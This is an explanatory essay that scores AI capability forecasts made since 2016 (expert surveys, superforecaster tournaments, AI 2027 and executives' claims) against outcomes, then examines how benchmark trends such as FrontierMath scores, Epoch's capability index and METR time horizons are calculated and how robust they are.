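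The optimists' dates were wrong, but computers eventually did much of what they had described, including winning at chess, proving important theorems and driving taxis. Skeptics did better when they said a goal would take longer than predicted than when they said computers could not reach it. This record gives more support to Marcus's claim that replacing workers could be a decade or more away than to his argument that neural networks lack something essential. Even the decade is uncertain, because a new method could shorten it, and neither Dreyfus nor Brooks foresaw the method that turned out to be important.

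## How forecasts since 2016 have turned out

Many forecasts since 2016 name a test, a number and a date, so they are easier to score than Simon's or Minsky's. The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at the main AI conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned subject experts and superforecasters in a 2022 tournament, and since 2025 it has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). For AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), 421 people predicted in the winter of 2024–25 what AI would do by the end of 2025. The scenario *AI 2027* also includes figures that anyone can check.

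Several of the questions concern two benchmarks. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from Python software projects.

| Group and date | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | When AI solves an open problem of the Millennium Prize type | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | Happened in July 2025 |
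| Subject experts, 2022 | The same | 8.6% | Happened in July 2025 |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027 | 10% | Happened in September 2026 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Superforecasters | Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
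| AI Digest respondents | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest respondents | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| AI Digest respondents | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| *AI 2027* | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| *AI 2027* | OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |

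Most of these forecasts were too low. Only the two for SWE-bench Verified were clearly too high.

### Researchers and superforecasters

The AI Impacts surveys go back furthest. In 2016 the median researcher expected AI to write a good high-school essay by about 2026, and chatbots could do it by 2023. The 2023 survey asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median researcher gave it a 50% chance by 2047. In the 2022 survey, the date for the same question was 2060. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so researchers may have been reacting to one product more than looking ahead.

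Researchers' worst forecast was about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 of them estimated when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. AI solved one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, 21 months after the survey.

LEAP's experts answered later and were asked an easier question, since substantial help from AI was enough. They still gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). They disagreed widely, and a quarter of them put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more. Todd, who expected faster progress than most of the panel, gave 7% by the end of 2027.

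One surprise cannot refute a 10% forecast, because events with a 10% chance do happen. The 2022 tournament is a better test, since 169 people forecast many questions and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. Four of the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* concern AI. Three are benchmark scores, on competition mathematics (MATH), exam questions across many subjects (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY). Subject experts had put the chances of AI reaching the scores it did at 21%, 25% and 44%, and superforecasters had put them at 9%, 7% and 20%. Across all four results, including the Olympiad, the experts' average was 25% and the superforecasters' was 10%.

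Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Neither group underestimated technological progress in general. Both expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and the median expert expected machines to capture 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

A likely explanation is that superforecasters had learned to expect little change, which is usually a good habit. In the tournament, individual forecasters could not beat a formula that assumed no change or one that continued the current trend. But a forecaster who expects little change will do badly when benchmark scores rise quickly, while the trend formula may do well.

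The LEAP panel made the same error three years later. In August 2025, Todd forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard competitive programming, Todd forecast 23% by the end of 2026, also well above average, and AI reached 53% a year before that.

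In spring 2026 the panel had a much more recent trend to work from. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the growth the panel had expected over eight months therefore appeared within three weeks. Todd had forecast six hours.

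Todd blames two mistakes for the low forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Todd also underestimated how quickly a benchmark score can rise once it leaves the bottom of its range.

On a ten-point scale of AI's impact by 2040, LEAP's superforecasters raised their average estimate by 0.39 points between summer 2025 and spring 2026, and experts raised theirs by 0.20. The superforecasters started lower and are now close to the experts.

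### Forecasters who already expected fast progress

AI Digest found most of its respondents through X and its own newsletter. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, which made them much more bullish than the conference researchers. Epoch AI compared their forecasts with the results and found the medians mostly close. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems on which a human expert's result counts as 1, the median forecast was 1.1 and the best score was 1.13. The forecasts were too low for computer use (60% against an actual 72.6%) and for Cybench, a set of professional cybersecurity tasks (62% against 82%). Some respondents had assumed that companies would not want to publish high scores on a hacking test.

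Their nearly perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards. These errors partly cancelled, so the combined median was within a point of the eventual result.

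Even so, they did much better than LEAP on the same benchmark. They answered at least six months before Todd, and most of them expected a higher score a year sooner. Following AI closely probably helped. They may also have started from a higher number, because the survey used OpenAI's result for o3, while Epoch AI's tests of the model gave no more than about 19%.

Their largest error was on the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which was $30.4 billion, almost twice what they expected. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, but this explains only part of the miss. If they had started from the better figure of $6.4 billion and assumed that revenue would triple, their forecast would have been $19.2 billion, still far too low.

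The respondents overestimated public concern. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advance as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. The respondents were bullish about AI and right about most test scores, but they underestimated what customers would pay.

*AI 2027* made a more demanding kind of forecast because it described a connected series of events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its writers, compared the pace of real events with the scenario's. A pace of 100% means on schedule, and 50% means that a change took twice as long as predicted. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%.

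The grade depends heavily on how one averages. The 15 individual predictions had a mean grade of 75% and a median of 84%. But seven of them concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category to keep one subject from dominating. They also had two grades for the 80% time horizon. Progress was 104% of the pace in a typical run of their forecasting model, but only 66% of the pace on the graph they had originally published, which contained an error.

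OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario's schedule, but its market value reached $500 billion about four months later than the scenario predicted. The scenario also expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise 13 points by mid-2025, but it rose 2.5 points.

A note from July 2026 raised the overall grade to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues estimated 70–90%. Some of the increase may come from dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions as too old, which removed the poor result on SWE-bench Verified. By November, METR's figures for Anthropic implied that AI's speedup of research was about five months ahead of the scenario. That is a large change from February, when the same measure was behind schedule, and it is only as reliable as METR's estimate.

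The scenario was mostly right about 2025. It described agents that looked impressive in chosen examples, often failed in practice and still found buyers, especially among programmers. It was less accurate about mid-2026. China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, and the writers count the public's low interest in AI as their biggest error.

Kokotajlo and colleagues later clarified that 2027 was the single year they considered most likely for superhuman AI when they published, and that their median dates were later. Critics who treat 2027 as their prediction are therefore being slightly unfair. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads the other 80% over the next twenty years, 2027 can be the most likely year even though superhuman AI will probably arrive later.

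### What company leaders and critics said

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that in three to six months AI would be "writing 90% of the code", but he didn't say whose code he meant. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it.

Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took Amodei's 90% forecast to cover all the code that anyone produces, and on that reading it failed. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* concluded later that year that the industry was nowhere near 90%. Six months after the forecast, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot to grade it, and the chatbot gave it an F.

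The forecast was more accurate if he meant code at Anthropic. In October 2025 Amodei said that AI was writing about 90% of the code for most of the company's teams, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* judged that month that this was not yet true of the company as a whole. By late January 2026, Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding agent, put the share at "pretty much 100%", according to Fortune (2026). Cherny's figure is an insider's estimate, but if it is roughly right, Anthropic reached 90% between one and four months after the later of Amodei's two dates, and nearly 100% a little early.

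Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) returns to Amodei's forecast, which its writer had put in a calendar, expecting to laugh at it a year later. It concludes that Amodei was wrong mainly in putting the point too simply. This seems fair, because a program can contain almost no hand-typed code and still need people to decide what it should do and to check that it does it.

Amodei made a harder forecast in January 2026, saying the industry might be six to twelve months from AI handling most of what software engineers do. The twelve months end in January 2027. The forecast had not come true at Google DeepMind by October, when most code changes still needed a person.

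Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), published by the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, marks this as a miss. That is too harsh on the first half of the claim, because by September 2025 programmers were giving Anthropic's coding agent real work and it was earning more than $500 million a year at its current rate. The second half looks wrong for most companies, which still had not deployed agents in October 2026. But Altman wrote only that these things "may" happen, so his claim would not be false even if neither had.

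In 2024, Elon Musk forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. The forecast failed, and Musk has in effect conceded this by moving the date to 2027.

In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, made the best forecast about AI in mathematics. Todd names him as one of the few people who predicted the progress of 2026. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy", but AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem fourteen months later.

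Marcus was right to reject Musk's 2025 deadline, but he was wrong about Schmidt and wrong to predict in 2024 that generative AI would soon flame out. Like earlier sceptics, he did better when he disputed a deadline than when he ruled out an advance.

### Why panels were too slow and leaders too early

The forecasting panels mostly underestimated AI, but only one of the five settled claims, the Olympiad gold medal, is listed in the ledger as a success. These two results are compatible.

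A missed deadline doesn't show how far off a forecast was. Suppose an executive predicts that something will take six months, a panel's median forecast is five years, and it takes nine months. The executive's forecast was three months too short, and the panel's was more than four years too long, but the panel's error gets little attention because no deadline passed. Amodei's forecast about code and the researchers' forecast about mathematics are real examples of these two errors.

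The panels and the leaders also mostly answered different questions. Panels did worst on benchmark scores, mathematics and revenue. They did better on measures that change slowly, and most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or total employment by now. Leaders have more often made claims about whole industries, the workforce or intelligence in general. Epoch AI quotes Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become more impressive at the speed people with short timelines expect, but more useful at the speed people with long timelines expect. The survey results mostly support this, except that revenue grew faster than even the bullish respondents expected.

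The ledger's 20% success rate is also a poor estimate of how often leaders are right. The ledger is meant to record the loudest predictions, which are likely to be more extreme than average. Only five of its eleven predictions had been settled by September 2026, and one of those was Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark about radiologists.

Todd suggests correcting the leaders' forecasts by multiplying their timelines by between one and three, so six months becomes six to eighteen. Todd does not list the claims behind this rule, but readers can test it on those above.

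| Claim | Time given | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code, counting only Anthropic | 3–6 months | 7–10 months |
| Amodei: AI writes essentially all code, counting only Anthropic | 12 months | About 10 months |
| *AI 2027*, at 65% of its predicted pace | 6 months | About 9 months |
| Musk: AI smarter than any single human | About 20 months | About 44 months, if his newer date is right |
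| Altman: agents change what companies produce | 12 months | More than 22 months for most companies |

Todd's rule fits these claims reasonably well, but they are a weak test of it. Amodei's results fit only on the reading that favours him, and Musk's fits only if one trusts another forecast by Musk. The longest delay in the rule is eighteen months, which is also the length of the period Todd reviewed. Short delays show up first in a review of such a short period. If an executive promised something in spring 2025 that will take four years, by October 2026 we would know only that it had not happened yet.

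Older claims have had more time to come true, but by Brooks's count the car executives' promises for 2025 or earlier had not done so, even late. Todd's rule may work for software that a company can build and use itself, but fail where a product has to be safe in public or thousands of other organisations have to change. Mustafa Suleyman's forecast of 12 to 18 months for most professional work falls partly into the second group. Even if the rule applied to it, the resulting range would be February 2027 to August 2030, which is too wide to help anyone plan.

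### How much a track record can tell us

Forecasters' scores depend heavily on which questions they are asked. About half of AI Digest's questions concerned benchmarks related to AI research, where forecasters could extrapolate from past results. They had much less evidence about AI's effects in the world, and their forecasts of those effects were worse. The same people would have looked less skilled in a survey with more questions about such effects. This is also a reason not to treat their success as evidence that they understand what will happen to jobs.

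Small differences in wording can change a forecast by decades. In the 2023 survey of researchers, the median forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. The median for when AI could fully automate every occupation was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should not be much later than the first. At least one answer must be a poor guide to what researchers would believe if they thought it through.

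Readers can misunderstand even a careful question. The announcement *Introducing LEAP* said the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI writing prize-worthy novels and finding new cures for cancer. The organisers corrected this summary after a reader objected, because they had actually asked panelists what share of the panel would later choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality. Someone who answers 23% might be almost certain that most of the panel will choose a slower scenario.

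The verdict on a forecast can also change within months. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner sketched AI revenue reaching an annual rate of about $100 billion. A two-year scorecard on the essay in spring 2026 did not count this as a success, because OpenAI was at about $25 billion and Anthropic at about $20 billion. By July the two companies together had reached $100 billion. The verdict now depends on whether Aschenbrenner's figure was for one company or several.

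Forecasters should also get credit for knowing how uncertain they are. Some of AI Digest's respondents gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. If they judged their uncertainty well, about 80% of those ranges should have contained it.

| Question | Ranges that contained the answer |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% |
| RE-Bench | 87% |
| Computer use (OSWorld) | 86% |
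| FrontierMath | 77% |
| Public concern | 73% |
| Cybench | 70% |
| Revenue | 58% |

These ranges were about as wide as they should have been for benchmarks, but much too narrow for revenue. Only about a third of the respondents gave usable ranges, and they may have been more careful than the rest. Experienced forecasters can also make their ranges too narrow. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, the AI Futures Project's August model had far too narrow a range for how much AI would be speeding up research by November.

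AI results tend to arrive together, so surprises should not be counted as fully separate pieces of evidence. If the four AI outcomes from the 2022 tournament were independent, the superforecasters' average probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But better language models raised the scores on all four tests, so someone who underestimated language models once would get all four questions wrong. The evidence is therefore closer to one large surprise than to four. The same applies to the forecasts for 2025 and 2026, many of which failed because progress sped up after reasoning models arrived.

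Nearly all the scored forecasts cover a single period of fast growth, from 2022 to 2026. If progress had slowed in 2025, the ranking of forecasters would probably look very different. The cautious superforecasters would have done well on FrontierMath, and the respondents who raised their forecasts after o3 would have looked gullible. The results are good evidence that people who expected slow progress over those years were wrong, but weaker evidence that those who expected fast progress know when it will end.

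Short-term accuracy has not shown who is right about the longer term, either. AI Digest's respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, though the difference could easily be chance. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

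More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the subject experts gave it 9%.

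## What benchmark trends measure

Forecasters underestimated scores on FrontierMath partly because test scores do not rise steadily, even when models improve at a steady pace. Since scores must stay between 0% and 100%, they rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

Suppose a test has a few easy problems, many of medium difficulty and a few very hard ones. Weak models solve only the easy problems, and their successors gain little until they can solve the medium ones. A small improvement then lets models solve many more problems, and the score climbs fast. The score flattens out when only the very hard problems are left, so the scores form an S on a graph.

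### FrontierMath in log-odds

Researchers can often straighten the S-shaped curve by converting scores into log-odds. If a model solves a share p of the problems, its odds of success are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 50% has log-odds of zero. On this scale, a rise from 96% to 98% is about nine times as large as a rise from 49% to 51%, because it halves the number of failures.

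| Date | Best FrontierMath score | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 2% | 1 to 49 | −3.9 |
| End of 2025 | 40% | 2 to 3 | −0.4 |
| September 2026 | 94% | 47 to 3 | 2.8 |

Measured in percentage points, progress doubled from about 3 a month in 2025 to 6 a month in 2026. In log-odds, it sped up much less, from about 0.27 a month to 0.35. Extending the 2025 trend in a straight line would have predicted a score of about 66% by September 2026 using percentage points and about 88% using log-odds, which is much closer to the actual 94%.

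However, the three scores do not come from the same set of problems. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) uses a version dated 28 February 2025, so the 2% probably came from an earlier one. The 94% came after a much larger revision. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the version released on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems by correcting 135 and removing 12, leaving 338. Digital Applied (2026) reports that scores then rose across the board.

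In the worst case, no model could have got credit for a flawed problem in the old version. In the main set, 128 of the 300 problems had errors, so the highest possible score would have been about 57%. A model that scored 40% would have solved about 70% of the sound problems. Its log-odds would then be 0.8 instead of −0.4, and monthly progress in log-odds would have slowed in 2026 from about 0.32 to 0.21. Some flawed problems were probably still answerable, so the real figures should be less extreme. The scores are strong evidence of a very large improvement, but they don't show whether it got faster in 2026.

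### Saturation, leaks and training to the test

A score of 94% on FrontierMath is close to saturation. About 285 of the main problems are private, so a model with that score fails only about 17 of them, and one at 97% would solve eight or nine more. If we treat the problems as a random sample of similar ones, a score of 94% is consistent with log-odds from 2.3 to 3.4. At a score of 40%, the range is less than half as wide. Remaining errors in the official answers also matter more at high scores. If 3% of those answers are still wrong, even a perfect mathematician would score only 97%.

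FrontierMath also grades only the final answer, which the model submits as a short program. A model can therefore get full credit for a right answer reached through bad reasoning, and the score does not show whether the model could have written a proof.

When a test saturates, researchers need other evidence. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics papers posted online in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. These figures can still rise a lot, but they depend on how often mathematicians use AI and how honestly they report it, as well as on what AI can do.

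High scores can also come from leaked answers. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to some of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a check for this on the hardest tier, where OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems and Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems, five of them from the withheld set. It therefore solved 25% of the withheld problems and 11% of those OpenAI had. If leaks had helped much, one would expect a higher rate on the problems OpenAI had. However, eight problems are too few to rule out a small advantage, and the check covers a model from 2025.

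On the same test, a model's score depends on how many attempts it gets. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems (13%) in each run, but not the same six, so its score with two attempts was 17%.

Even without a leak, a developer can raise a score by training a model on thousands of problems that resemble the test. The model gets better at that kind of problem, but the score exaggerates how much it has improved at anything else. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering. Heavy training on mathematics could explain this, although skill in mathematics may simply be easier to train.

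### Combined indices

An index that combines many benchmarks can still measure progress after one of them saturates. To build the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. A steep slope means that scores rise sharply as capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. The predicted log-odds of a model's score are a × (C − D), and Epoch AI fits all the values to the known scores at once. For example, if two models score 88% and 27% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, their log-odds are about 2 and −1, so their capabilities are about three units apart. Models that never took the same benchmark can still be compared through other models whose benchmarks overlap with theirs.

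The scale of Epoch AI's index is arbitrary. Epoch AI first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and later, after changing the scale, 150. A score of 150 therefore doesn't mean that a model is twice as capable as one that scores 75.

The post *METR Time Horizons* reports that the index has risen about twice as fast since early 2024 as it did before, and that time horizons show a similar change. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026), which Gregory Lewis wrote while under contract to the research organisation Forethought, suggests that changes in the tests may explain some of this. From 2024 onwards, researchers published many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. The slopes of these benchmarks are also about 1.5 times as steep on average. If the mix of tests shifts towards what new models do best, their general capability will seem to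 have improved faster than it has.

Lewis says the evidence that points become easier to gain higher on the index is far from conclusive. Steeper slopes would also appear if progress had sped up and the newer tests were better at telling models apart. Still, the possibility affects METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed, because the estimate is a ratio of two slopes on a similar index. If a point is easier to gain at 150 than at 130, part of the estimated acceleration comes from the scale.

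### How METR calculates a time horizon

An index score is hard to relate to anything outside the index. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring AI in units of human working time instead. This also lets researchers put very weak and very strong models on one graph. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* points out that nobody could forecast future AIs' benchmark scores while tests hard enough for them did not exist.

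METR first hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of its tasks against the clock. It averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean so that one very slow person has less influence. For the remaining tasks, it relies mainly on experts' estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve that the organisation fits to these results. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, then

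ln(p/(1 − p)) = β × (ln h − ln t)

A computer finds the values of h and β that best fit each model's results. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any other success rate:

horizon at p = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

The horizon measures how hard a task an AI can do, not how long it can work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. The people METR times start with no knowledge of the project, like new freelancers, so an experienced employee might need much less time. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share the graph as a sign that AI will soon replace office workers. METR warns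 that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate jobs, partly because METR's tasks are much cleaner than most real work.

### Results and extrapolation

METR first estimated that AI models' time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. In its update of 20 November 2026, it put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They remain weaker at judgement tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

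| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Best model | March 2025 | About 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Best public model | November 2026 | Up to 27 hours |

Going from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. This check is much cruder than METR's fit because it uses only two points, from different sets of tasks, but the result is far closer to 3.6 months than to seven.

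A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. *METR Time Horizons* had already estimated that pace from METR's January data, but predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of the companies' computing power. A company can quickly multiply its spending on a new method only while that spending is small. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

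Forecasts depend heavily on which doubling time one uses. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates a doubling time of 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for the first part of 2025. Going from 27 hours to a working month of about 167 hours takes 2.6 doublings, and going from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 6.2.

| Doubling time | Period it describes | Months to a 167-hour horizon | Months to a 2,000-hour horizon |
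|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | METR's latest estimate | 9 | 22 |
| 135 days | First part of 2025 | 12 | 28 |
| 185 days | 2024 | 16 | 38 |
| 7 months | 2019 to early 2025 | 18 | 43 |

The horizon reaches a working month in about September 2027 at the fastest rate and about June 2028 at the slowest, a gap of nine months. For a working year, the gap is almost two years. Errors in the starting point matter less. If the true horizon today is half METR's estimate, every date is later by one doubling time.

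All these calculations assume that growth stays exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity by a certain date. That result cannot rule out an S-shaped curve, since its early part looks just like an exponential. Until growth starts to slow, the data contain almost no information about where an S-shaped curve would level off.

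### From 50% to 99%

A model that succeeds half the time at 27-hour tasks is much less useful than one that almost always succeeds. A simple way to estimate its horizon at higher success rates is to assume that every minute of a task carries the same small risk of a fatal mistake. The chance of completing a task of length t is then 0.5^(t/h), where h is the 50% horizon. This gives an 80% horizon of about a third of h, and a 99% horizon of about one-seventieth of h.

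Real models have done somewhat worse than a constant failure rate would predict. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. With a constant failure rate, its 80% horizon would have been 44 minutes. Under METR's formula, GPT-5's two horizons imply a slope (β) of about 0.8, which one can also apply to a model with a 27-hour horizon.

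| Success rate | Horizon with a constant failure rate | Horizon with GPT-5's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 6 minutes |

The 99% figures are guesses from a formula, because METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. To measure them, it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow at a similar pace. If they do, and the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach 27 hours about 22 to 29 months after the 50% horizon did. For jobs where mistakes are expensive and hard to spot, this delay matters more than any date for the 50% horizon.

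Repeated attempts at a task help less than they would if each attempt were independent. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. More attempts would have helped only with the rest, so its success rate on these tasks could not have risen much above two-thirds.

### How well the method holds up

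METR's time horizon estimates are least certain for the best models, because few of its tasks are long enough to challenge them. The set it introduced in January had 228 tasks, of which 31 took eight hours or more. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the other times. Adding longer tasks takes a lot of work. According to a comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, METR researchers spent several working years collecting an incomplete set of human times.

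In January, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 was then estimated at 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Cotra, gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. After seeing the estimate, Cotra decided in March that the January forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative, but one model's result is a weak reason to change a forecast. METR's November figure of 27 hours was close to the original guess, though it comes from different tasks.

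The shape of the fitted curve can also produce odd results. When METR changed Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered record was better than the real one. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. When a model fails a few very easy tasks, the formula can fit those failures only with a shallow curve, which reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the failures makes the curve steeper, so it reaches 50% at a shorter length. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%, so the gap between the two horizons is probably smaller than METR's standard method suggests.

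A few tasks can change a model's estimated horizon as much as the choice of curve can. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Leaving them out lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, though most models' horizons changed by no more than 10%. Nearly all the drop came from a few machine-learning problems, and Opus 4.6 also did well on similar problems elsewhere. The public tasks may have leaked into the model's training data, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the ones responsible for the drop.

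In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on all 228 tasks. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data. They found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's did, on all 12 of their measures.

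This may explain part of the apparent acceleration in 2024. The best models' horizons were about four minutes early that year and reached an hour by March 2025, so they crossed the easy stretch in about twelve months. It cannot explain the growth from one hour to 27 hours since then. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and their curves for the strongest models nearly match METR's.

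Another reanalysis, published on 29 November, looked at errors in the human times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is stable because an error that multiplies every human time by the same amount shifts all the models' horizons together.

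An error that grew with task length would change the trend. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger programmers, for example, its times for the long tasks would be shorter than an ordinary professional would need, and true growth would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Defining the horizon by comparison with people makes it even less stable. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* discusses a version set at the task length where the AI's and people's success rates cross. On METR's existing human results, Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with people, so its horizon came out absurdly long. If well-paid people could do twice as well on the longest tasks, the same model's horizon would be only 35.9 minutes. The trend was again much steadier than the measurement of any one model, since the same assumption moved the estimated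 date for reaching human level on these tasks only from early to late 2026.

### Whether capability has a natural scale

Lewis objects to treating any of these numbers as amounts of capability. Ten degrees is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the Celsius scale, but nobody has found a unit of AI capability that works this way. A benchmark can usually show that one model is better than another, but not that the gap between them is twice as large as some other gap.

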